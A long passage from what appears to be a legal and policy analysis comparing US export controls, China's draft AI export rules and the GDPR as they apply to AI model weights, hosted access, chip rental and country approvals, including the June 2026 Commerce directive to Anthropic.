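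China's ranking test can cover strong models that fall below both thresholds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters are too few to meet the parameter test, but 荣 ranks it among the world's top ten models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, so 荣 expects no real restriction on the open versions of these models. Only ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, would then be restricted.

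A ranking is relative, however. When a competitor releases a better model, the tenth-placed model drops to eleventh and passes the test even though its weights haven't changed. If thirty models could help someone make a pathogen, the ranking would restrict only ten of them. Neither 荣 nor 上游新闻 says which ranking would be used.

The biology model in the table is the most worrying case. BIS gave models trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences as an example of the danger, and such models can be small. The one in the table has about 1/170 of the threshold compute and 1/200 of the threshold parameters, and it would probably not appear in a ranking of general ability.

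### Naming models one at a time

The Commerce Department did not need this arithmetic in June 2026, when it sent Anthropic a directive about the company's two most advanced models. A government can issue such a directive as soon as testers find a dangerous ability, whether in a small biology model or a large general one. Naming a specific model also avoids restricting harmless models of the same size.

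But a letter to one company does not bind its competitors, even if their models are equally dangerous. It can also be unclear whether the letter covers successors or fine-tuned versions of the model it names. And officials can only name a model they know about, which is a serious limitation when developers use their strongest models internally before announcing them.

The Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the US controls, requires rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely", as BIS notes in the diffusion framework. Developers can use a compute threshold to work out for themselves whether the government will restrict their next model. A letter can be timely, but it gives other developers no general criterion for predicting this.

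### Compute against capability tests

Governments could instead write a test for dangerous abilities into the rule and apply it to every developer. Such tests already exist, including the simulated network intrusion that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, but 上游新闻 argues that assessing its risks needs no comparable investment, so research institutes and government departments that have never built such a model could do it.

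However, ten attempts are too few for a legal cut-off. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. With six successes, it runs from 26 to 88 per cent. If the law restricted models that succeed more than 30 per cent of the time, neither result would show whether the model was over the limit. Ten successes in a hundred attempts would narrow the range to between 5 and 18 per cent, but the test would cost ten times as much.

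Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. An exporter that wants a low score has little reason to search for the prompts that bring out a dangerous ability, and a recipient of the weights can later strengthen that ability by fine-tuning. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to send abroad. An exporter could also misreport its compute, but it cannot reduce the amount it has already used.

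Compute also has the advantage of being known before training begins because, as BIS points out, developers of advanced models set a compute budget at the outset. A company can therefore tell months ahead that its next model will be controlled, and can protect the weights from the first day of training. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test, and the weights may be stolen before then.

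This argument is stronger for security during training than for exports. By the time a company wants to send weights abroad, the model exists and testers can examine it. A rule could use both measures. Developers who train models above a compute threshold would have to secure the weights and submit to testing, and whether a model needs a licence would depend on its test results. That would handle large models better than either measure alone. It would still miss the small biology model, unless lawmakers set a much lower compute threshold for models trained on biological sequences or required tests for them at any size.

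## What counts as a transfer

Lawmakers have to decide which acts count as transferring weights, as well as which weights to control. The obvious act is sending the file to another country, but a foreign engineer can also work on the file at the developer's head office, a user abroad can query a model hosted in the developer's country, and a foreign company can run a model on chips it rents over the internet. All four acts can give someone in another country the use of a dangerous capability, and European, American and Chinese rules treat them differently. The GDPR column below assumes that the weights contain personal data, since Chapter V doesn't otherwise apply.

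| Act | GDPR | US export law | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the file abroad | Transfer, if the recipient is a separate organisation | Export, though often without a licence | Export, if the model is restricted |
| Letting a foreign employee handle it at home | No transfer | Deemed export | No export on the ministry's test |
| Answering a foreign user's prompts | At most a transfer of the personal data in the answers | Disputed since June 2026 | No export, if the model is restricted |
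| Renting out chips | Transfer, if personal data goes back to a foreign customer | No export in itself, but selling the chips may need a licence | No export on the ministry's test |

### Sending the file abroad

The GDPR restricts transfers but doesn't define the term. The EDPB defined it in its Guidelines 05/2021, finalised in 2023. An organisation subject to the GDPR makes a transfer when it sends personal data, or makes it available, to another organisation outside the European Economic Area. Remote viewing can be enough. If a Paris developer lets a maintenance firm in Seoul open files on its French servers, the developer has transferred the personal data in them, even if the firm never saves a copy.

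The recipient must be a separate organisation, such as a supplier or a subsidiary. In one of the EDPB's examples, an employee of a Polish company travels to India and opens the company's database from a laptop. This is not a transfer, because the employee is part of the company. The company must still keep the data secure, and may have to forbid staff to take laptops to some countries. But Chapter V would not apply if an engineer at a European developer carried its entire model to India on a portable drive.

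Under US law the same trip would be an export, because the term covers any sending or taking of a controlled item out of the country. Making software available for download abroad counts too, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

Many exports need no licence, however, and weights have recently become easier to export. On 19 November 2026 BIS formally rescinded the diffusion framework, which it had never enforced. This removed 4E091, the control-list entry for the weights of large closed models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A US developer can now generally send its weights abroad without a licence, unless the destination is under embargo, the developer knows of a forbidden recipient or use, or BIS has told the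 developer in writing that it needs one.

When China's commerce ministry (商务部) presented the October draft, it said that an export takes place when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad, which the ministry calls local deployment, therefore needs a licence. The exporter can get the licence automatically if it installs the model in its own overseas cloud or in another setting where the risk is fairly controllable.

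The ministry makes an exception for lightweight deployment on users' own devices. If a model runs on a phone in Jakarta, the ministry doesn't count that as an export, even though the weights are on the phone and have therefore left China. Presumably it expects such versions to be too weak to matter. But the ministry's answers don't specify a size limit, and developers keep finding ways to make small models more capable.

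### The foreign engineer at head office

American export law also covers some transfers entirely inside the United States. If a company in San Francisco releases controlled technology or source code to an engineer who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, the law deems the release an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release to an engineer who was born in China and is now a Canadian citizen therefore counts as an export to Canada.

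Weights probably fall under this rule. The Harvard Law Review essay on the Fable case accepts that employees who use model weights directly receive a release of technology. It cites the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who called the weights "the actual technology item itself".

The rule suits know-how better than weights. An engineer who has learned how to etch an advanced chip takes home knowledge that no border search can find. Nobody can memorise a model's trillions of weights, and looking at them teaches almost nothing, so the danger is that the engineer will copy the file. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. On that reasoning, an engineer who can run the model but can't read or copy its files may not have received the weights. A developer could then reduce both its legal exposure and the risk of theft by restricting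 who can copy the files.

Nationality is a poor guide to who might steal model weights. Under the deemed-export rule, a licensing officer would examine a Canadian researcher but not an American colleague who has the same access and is in debt. The GDPR does not consider an employee's nationality. It treats a foreign engineer in the Paris office as part of the company, like an employee travelling to India, so giving the engineer access is not a transfer.

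The Chinese ministry's test is based on territory, so a foreign engineer who works on a restricted model in Beijing has not exported it. The ministry's temporary registration duty covers a change of owner or controller but not the hiring of foreigners. China's Export Control Law of 2020 does cover supplying controlled items to foreign individuals, but the ministry based the AI draft on the Foreign Trade Law.

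### The June 2026 directive

Until June 2026, most American companies assumed that hosting a model for foreign users was not an export. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

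On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The government was worried about what Fable 5 could do in a cyber attack after another company's researchers reported a weakness in the model's safeguards. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter required a licence to export, re-export or transfer Fable 5 or a second model, including to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered foreign staff at Anthropic's American offices.

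Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed the directive, arguing that other available models had the abilities that had alarmed the government and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

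The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless made the case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026). Loveless argued that if officials believed foreigners could obtain dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop the deemed export first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. The best argument for the letter is speed, because a public rulemaking takes months and a capability that has spread in the meantime cannot be recalled.

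What the letter could achieve depended on whether Anthropic was right about the other models. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two theories of control. Under the first, a government can restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere. Under the second, it can restrict any model with a sensitive capability. The first theory requires officials to know what every other model can do, while the second is easier to administer and could cover nearly every advanced model. The government did not say publicly which theory it was applying.

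On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown notes that the letter contained no exemption for Fable 5. Mythos 5 therefore became available again first, to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. That makes sense if the government was mainly concerned with who was using the models, since it could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

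The government lifted the controls on 30 June, which Lutnick confirmed on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after nearly three weeks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes stronger safeguards and several commitments to the government, including early access to future models for testing and quick warnings about serious misuse. These commitments may do more to prevent proliferation than the shutdown did, because officials can act on test results before a release. But they are voluntary and bind only Anthropic.

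### The legal grounds and the lawsuit

The Commerce Department cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS notify a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter.

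A rule about military intelligence in a few countries is an odd basis for barring ordinary users elsewhere, such as a Canadian paralegal. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but calls the worldwide licence requirement "without precedent". The government could reply that a provider can't block only Russian users if it can't tell them from Canadians. That would justify a temporary halt better than a lasting ban, since Anthropic could eventually have built identity checks.

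The letter also treated the model itself as the controlled item, which Mayer Brown says would be a first. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify such an item. The word "models" has been in that definition since at least 1996 and was not written with AI models in mind.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company with employees in Canada, sued the US government. Legion was an Anthropic customer and had built its platform on Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an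 injunction.

No ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* had been reported by early December 2026. The government withdrew the restriction a week after Legion filed, so it can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Courts sometimes hear such cases anyway when the defendant could repeat the action, and the Commerce Department could send another letter. Until a court rules or Congress legislates, an American company that hosts a powerful model can't be sure whether serving foreigners is an export.

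### Whether an answer is a release

A deemed export occurs only if a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person. The argument against the government treating hosted access as a deemed export is that users receive only the model's answers.

BIS had taken this view of cloud services for years. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, it concluded that supplying computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the EAR. In a second opinion, in 2011, it concluded that a cloud provider needed no deemed-export licence for its foreign administrators, because the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data. A third, in 2014, concerned software that customers use remotely. According to the Wiley alert, BIS's position was that a company that let foreigners use software on an American server was not exporting it, provided they could not download it and received no code,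 licence key or controlled technology.

The opinions remain on the BIS website, and companies have relied on them widely. But they answer particular companies' questions, and BIS wrote them when remote software meant things like accounting programs and engineering tools. Those programs gave users the results of calculations, while Fable 5 could give them original work that would otherwise take a skilled specialist. The government could argue that this difference calls for a new interpretation, but it would then have to explain why it announced the interpretation in a letter to one company.

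The Harvard Law Review essay adds an argument from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a tool turns it into object code, which computers run and people can hardly read. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code. With time and effort, a skilled person can reconstruct a rough version of the source from the object code, but BIS still doesn't treat handing over the object code as a release of the source. By the same reasoning, letting someone use a model should not count as releasing its weights merely because they might reconstruct some of its abilities.

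The comparison favours Anthropic even more than the essay suggests, because someone with object code has the complete program, while a user of a hosted model has only its answers. But the comparison does not cover sending object code out of the country, which is an export like any other.

Rozenshtein has suggested that the government could instead argue that some individual answers are controlled technology, if they contain information needed to develop an item on the control list. A provider whose model gave a foreign user working instructions for making a controlled missile part would clearly have released controlled technology. This theory fits the purpose of export control well, because it restricts only dangerous information. But a provider can't apply for a licence for an answer that doesn't exist yet, so in practice it would have to filter answers or refuse certain subjects. The June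 letter did not rely on this theory, since it named the models and not their outputs.

### What distillation adds to the argument

The government's best reply is that a model's answers can transfer its abilities abroad if someone collects enough of them. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. But the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

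In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors, and Anthropic has long favoured tighter controls on China. They count the questions put to Claude, and nobody outside the three companies knows how much the answers improved their models. But even a tenth of that traffic would be far more than the "theoretical or potential access" that BIS has said is not a release. The object-code comparison is therefore weaker than it first appears, because BIS could tolerate reverse engineering of software as a remote possibility, while developers appear to use distillation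 routinely.

The same figures show why a rule against distillation would be hard to write. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens (an illustrative figure), the three campaigns together yielded 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what a developer might use to train one large model. Even the largest campaign would probably have fallen well short of the one-tenth share at which the diffusion framework would have started counting the teacher's compute. A small amount of data can still matter a great deal, because developers can use it late in training to teach specific skills, such as writing code or using tools.

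Distillation also doesn't justify a ban on every foreign user. Someone who asks Fable 5 twenty questions has not extracted the model, but the June letter applied both to that person and to a laboratory with thousands of accounts. Anthropic already barred customers in China during the campaigns, and the developers got in with false accounts. A nationality rule would change little unless providers verified their customers' identities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide to the directive, advises developers and their customers to consider controls for assessing users' nationality.

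A narrower rule might require identity checks only for high-volume customers and require providers to look for groups of accounts that behave alike. It would not affect most lawful use, but it would make distillation slower and more expensive, which is probably the most that any rule on hosted access can do.

### Hosted access in China and Europe

China's commerce ministry took the opposite position from the June letter. It allows a Chinese company to offer a restricted model to foreigners through an API, website, app or subscription service, and does not count this as exporting the model's technology.

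This line between hosting a model and installing it abroad lets companies tell which side a planned product falls on, and a developer that only hosts its model keeps control of it. The line also suits China's commercial interests, since Chinese developers sell hosted access all over the world. But it prevents proliferation only if providers monitor their customers, which the export rule doesn't require. The group that used Anthropic's coding agent for espionage in 2025 needed only hosted access.

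The ministry stated this exemption for restricted models, but not for the technologies it proposes to prohibit outright, such as AI-driven generation of malicious code. If a company in Shenzhen offered such a tool to foreigners through an API, the technology would stay in China, so there might be no export under the ministry's general test. But the ministry wants to keep this technology from malicious users, who could do as much damage with the hosted tool as with a copy of it. Chinese criminal law might prohibit the service even if the export catalogue did not.

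Under the GDPR, a model's answer can count as a transfer only if it contains personal data. Suppose a model in Paris gives a recruitment firm in Seoul the telephone number of a private person in Lyon. The developer has made personal data available to an organisation abroad, which appears to meet the EDPB's definition of a transfer. If an individual in Seoul asks the same question for purely personal reasons, there is probably no transfer. The definition requires the recipient to be one that the GDPR would treat as handling data on its own account or for someone else, and purely personal use falls outside that.

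The EDPB did not write its guidelines with chatbots in mind, and a regulator might take a different view of either case. Distillation could fall outside the rules entirely. If a laboratory collected 13 million answers about programming and none of them mentioned an identifiable person, Chapter V would not apply.

### Renting out the chips

A company can run its model on chips in another country. A Chinese developer that can't buy the best Nvidia processors can rent them in a Malaysian data centre, upload its weights and work from Beijing. The chips stay in Malaysia, and any weights that cross a border are the developer's own.

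Because of the 2009 opinion, US export controls did not generally stop data centres from offering this. The diffusion framework covered one case, in which a foreign customer trained a model on rented American chips and then exported the controlled weights without a licence. The cloud provider might then have aided the violation. *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), published on the law firms' site Trade Compliance Resource Hub, explained that providers should ask customers whether they intended to export the model, and apply for a licence if it needed one. The framework still treated the departure of the weights as the export, and the provider's duty ended with the framework.

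The rule that replaced it in November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls the supply of chips and does not call remote use an export. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they are going to a data centre that will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies covered by the rule. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The seller commits the violation by shipping chips for a forbidden use, so whether the seller needs a licence depends on the data centre's customers.

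According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay below the limit by dividing a customer's work among linked sites. The rule also applies if a data centre buys chips for permitted customers and later uses them for Chinese customers. Operators that were already supplying such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users.

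BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s.

That is many chips for running a model but very few for training a leading one. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, so a Chinese company could run more than twenty copies of a model that size without reaching the limit. But a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 760 chips more than ten years, at 400 trillion useful operations a second each. This fits BIS's stated aim of stopping companies from countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models. The rule therefore hinders independent training, which controls on weights cannot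 prevent, but it does little to stop a group that already has a dangerous model from finding somewhere to run it.

The rule also seems to leave out data centres in the United States. BIS says the restriction applies to exports and transfers to overseas data centres, and chips that an American company installs in Virginia have not been exported. A Chinese company in Beijing that rents them would then be in the position that the old opinions describe. The Wiley alert concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position without overturning it entirely.

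The Remote Access Security Act would address that gap by amending the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending in Congress at the end of June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), it would probably require stricter checks on customers, like those banks make.

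The bill also matters for the Fable dispute. Mayer Brown treats it as evidence that BIS lacks the power it used in June, because Congress would not need to grant a power that BIS already had. The Institute for Security and Technology, however, writes that the bill aims to "clarify" that some remote access falls under existing controls. Legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt, so a pending bill is weak evidence either way. If Congress enacts it, the argument over the 2009 opinion will matter much less for chips. Whether it would also settle the status of hosted models depends on whether models are controlled items, and the control list has had no entry for them since November.

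BIS can also regulate remote use by attaching conditions to licences. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires the Chinese recipient to check its customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). BIS has few ways to confirm that a company in China does so.

The GDPR can apply to rented chips too. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company outside Europe sends its customers' data to a European service provider for processing. The provider makes a transfer when it sends the results back, even if none of the customers has ever been to Europe. A Frankfurt data centre that runs a Korean company's model on personal data would likewise make a transfer when it returned the results. The Chinese ministry's answers about hosted models do not cover renting out chips without a model, but no restricted technology leaves China when a foreign customer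 runs its own model in a Chinese data centre.

### Files that stay encrypted

American law has one exemption that could be important for weights. Since 2016, section 734.18 of the EAR has provided that sending or storing technology or software abroad is not an export if four conditions are met:

- the material is unclassified
- it stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it
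- the encryption meets a US government standard or is at least as effective
- nobody intentionally stores the file in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo

BIS wrote its encryption exclusion for companies that keep engineering files in the cloud and can't always tell which country a server is in. It would also apply to weights. An American developer could keep an encrypted backup of its best model in a Dublin data centre, with the key in California, without exporting anything. Under the GDPR, by contrast, giving an encrypted file of personal data to a foreign hosting company is generally still a transfer, and the encryption is one of the safeguards that can make it lawful.

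The American exemption does not allow a developer to send a controlled model to a forbidden customer and email the key afterwards. Under section 734.19, passing on a key while knowing that the recipient will use it to open a controlled file requires the same authorisation as sending the file. The EDPB's guidelines similarly list giving someone the password to a file among the ways of making data available.

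If an encrypted copy of a model's weights is already abroad, a thief needs only the key. A typical key is 32 bytes long, and an insider could read it out over the telephone. The files of Kimi K3, by comparison, take up 1.56 terabytes, and a network administrator has some chance of noticing that much data leaving. But a developer can guard a key more closely than a large file, for instance by storing it in a tamper-resistant device or by dividing it among several employees so that none of them can decrypt the weights alone.

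The exemption also covers only sending and storage. Once the developer decrypts the weights in Dublin to serve customers, it can no longer rely on section 734.18. Some newer chips keep a model encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, and receive the key only after a check confirms that they are running approved software. A developer might argue that weights protected this way never reach anyone abroad in readable form. BIS wrote the exemption before such chips were available for AI, and its wording does not settle whether a processor in a foreign data centre can count as the intended recipient.

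## Approving countries

A government that controls where model weights may go can examine each recipient separately, or it can approve a whole country and let the weights go to almost anyone there. The European Union approves countries for personal data through adequacy decisions, and the American diffusion framework sorted countries into three groups for chips and weights. Approving whole countries saves a great deal of paperwork, but for weights it also means relying on each country's laws to keep the files safe in every data centre there.

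### How the EU approves a country

The European Commission chooses which countries to consider for an adequacy decision, though a government can ask for talks. In 2017 the Commission said it would consider trade, the volume of data flows and the political relationship, among other things. Its officials compare the country's law with the GDPR and negotiate over the gaps. Japan and South Korea both wrote extra rules for European data during their talks.

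Under the formal procedure described in the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, the Commission proposes a decision, the EDPB gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve the proposal, and the Commission adopts it. Companies can then send personal data to the approved country as freely as between EU member states. The European Parliament and the Council can ask the Commission at any time to amend or withdraw a decision, but only on the ground that the Commission exceeded its powers.

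Brazil went through these steps in 143 days, from 5 September 2025 to 26 January 2026, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted implementing decision on adequate level of protection*. That doesn't include earlier talks, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes the whole approval process as lengthy and untransparent. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU move closer to landmark data protection agreement* (2026) reported in November that negotiations with Kenya had ended, but the Commission has not yet adopted a decision, which would be its first for an African country.

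The GDPR requires "adequate" protection, which the Court of Justice has interpreted since 2015 as "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. The law firm Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains that a country can reach that level without having identical rules. The European Commission has to consider, among other things, how far the country's authorities can access data, whether people can go to court, what happens when a recipient passes data on, and whether an independent authority supervises compliance.

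As of early December 2026, 16 countries and territories have adequacy decisions from the European Commission: Andorra, Argentina, Brazil (added in January 2026), Canada, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, Israel, the Isle of Man, Japan, Jersey, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay. The European Patent Organisation, an international body, also has one. Two of the decisions are partial. Canada's covers only commercial organisations, and the US decision covers only companies that have joined the Data Privacy Framework.

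The Commission must review its decisions periodically. For Brazil, it must do so every four years, Duball reports in *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*. The Commission approved South Korea in December 2021 but did not publish its first review until July 2026. Its first review of the eleven decisions made under the GDPR's predecessor came out in January 2024, when the Swiss decision was more than 23 years old. The United Kingdom's decision of June 2021 had an expiry date instead, so the Commission had to extend it in June 2025 and renew it that December.

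### Two American arrangements struck down and a third under appeal

The Commission has approved transfers to the United States three times. The first arrangement, Safe Harbor (2000), covered American companies that promised to follow its privacy principles. In 2013 the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained to Ireland's data-protection authority that Facebook was sending his data to a country whose intelligence agencies could read it. The authority declined to investigate because the Commission had already found the arrangement adequate.

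An Irish court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice. In *Schrems I* (October 2015), the Court held that national authorities must examine such complaints, although only the Court can declare a Commission decision invalid. It then struck down Safe Harbor because the Commission had not established that American law limited the agencies' access to what was necessary, and because Europeans could not challenge that access in court.

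The second arrangement, the Privacy Shield, followed in July 2016 and added American assurances about surveillance and an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints. In *Schrems II* (July 2020), the Court struck it down too, again over surveillance and redress (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). The ombudsperson could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

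President Biden responded in October 2022 with an executive order that restricted the agencies' activities, and the attorney general issued a regulation establishing a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The Commission approved the third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul it. He argued that the review court depended on the executive and that American agencies collected European data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or independent authority.

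The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. *Protection des données* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, gives the General Court's reasons. Only the attorney general can remove the review court's judges, and only for cause. Neither the attorney general nor the agencies may obstruct or improperly influence the judges' work. The General Court also read *Schrems II* as requiring at least after-the-fact judicial review of bulk collection, which the review court provides.

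The General Court examined American law as it stood in July 2023, when the Commission adopted the decision. It pointed out that the Commission must keep monitoring that law and can suspend, amend or repeal the decision if the law changes.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds:

- the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges don't make it independent
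- the review court is not a tribunal previously established by law
- bulk collection needs prior authorisation
- the president can secretly update the list of purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk

The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make when they join the Data Privacy Framework. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), Schrems's organisation, noyb, counts 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision and calls on the Commission to withdraw the decision. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*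 (2026), the EDPB's chair, Talus, asked the Commission to assess the ruling's effect, because independent supervision is one of the GDPR's criteria for adequacy.

Officials on both sides told a conference in November that the arrangement, which has more than 3,700 participants, was not in danger. Propp and Swire (2026), in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, also defend the system for surveillance complaints. A good argument for their view is that the ruling prevents Congress from protecting officials against dismissal, whereas the review court's protections come from the executive's own rules. But the executive can repeal those rules, so they are a weak basis for a long-term approval.

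Schrems is preparing another challenge, which may threaten the arrangement more than Latombe's. In *Schrems I* the Court of Justice said it must consider events after a decision's adoption. If the new case reaches the Court through a national court, as his earlier ones did, the Court could consider the *Slaughter* ruling directly.

### What the three American groups could receive

The diffusion framework controlled advanced chips and the weights of closed models above its compute threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to send either anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country. The chip limits below are converted into Nvidia H100s, at about 15,800 units of processing performance each.

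| Group | Members | Chips | Controlled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The United States and 18 others | No licence for local companies that certify compliance | No licence for local companies with the required security |
| Middle | Most other countries | About 1,700 H100s a year per buyer without a licence; about 50,000 per country under licence until the end of 2027 | Presumption of denial for local companies |
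| Embargoed | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

Ten of the 18 favoured foreign destinations were EU members: Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A country in the middle group could double its chip limit by giving the United States suitable security assurances. Companies approved in advance as validated end users could receive chips outside the country limit.

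Under a presumption of denial, BIS normally refuses the licence, so a company from the middle group had little more chance of receiving controlled weights than one from China. The company's home country mattered more than the server's location. A company headquartered in a favoured country could store the weights in a middle-group country if it met the security conditions. Microsoft could therefore have run a controlled model in Warsaw, while a Polish company would have needed a licence to receive the weights, even at a subsidiary in Paris.

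That makes some sense as a control on proliferation, because the government can pressure a company based in the United States or a close ally. But it doesn't address theft from the building. A Polish spy or a corrupt technician in Warsaw could do the same damage whether an American or a Polish company owned the data centre.

The chip limit also left room for large training runs. A country that put all 50,000 H100s in one cluster, with each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, could have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. BIS wanted the middle group to be able to develop models "short of the frontier", and it expected the frontier to keep moving, so it did not intend to keep these countries below that threshold permanently.

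### How the United States chose, and who objected

BIS gave two criteria for the favoured list. A country's government had to have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in certain ways. In the part of the rule on chips, those uses had to advance the shared security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its allies, while in the part on weights they were activities that might bring significant economic benefits. BIS arrived at the same list in both parts, even though these tests are quite different.

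The list left out 17 EU members, including Poland, Portugal, Austria and the three Baltic states. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission objected in a joint statement by Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič. They argued that the EU was a close security partner of the United States and should be able to buy advanced chips without limits. The Polish government also protested. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that customers in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones.

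Smith's company wanted to sell to those customers, and nobody could test the prediction because BIS never enforced the rule. The Europeans had a stronger argument. Poland and Germany apply the same EU regulation on dual-use exports, so their written law can't explain why Germany was on the list and Poland wasn't. National authorities issue the licences and enforce the regulation, and Germany's may well do this better than Poland's, but BIS gave no assessment of individual countries.

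The split would also have divided the EU's single market. A German company could have bought chips for use in Berlin without a licence, but would have needed an authorisation to move them to a data centre in Poland.

The American government argued that export controls can easily fail. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions. It considered the risk greater for weights, which are easy to copy, and saw some danger even in allied countries with good export controls. The limits were also meant to encourage companies to accept security conditions in return for more chips. The middle group could still use the most advanced American models through an API, since the rule placed no new restrictions on hosted access.

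Hosted access addresses the complaint about weights better than the complaint about chips. A hospital in Lisbon can use a hosted model without holding a copy, but access to someone else's model doesn't give a Portuguese developer the chips to train a new one.

### Withdrawn in 2025, repealed in 2026

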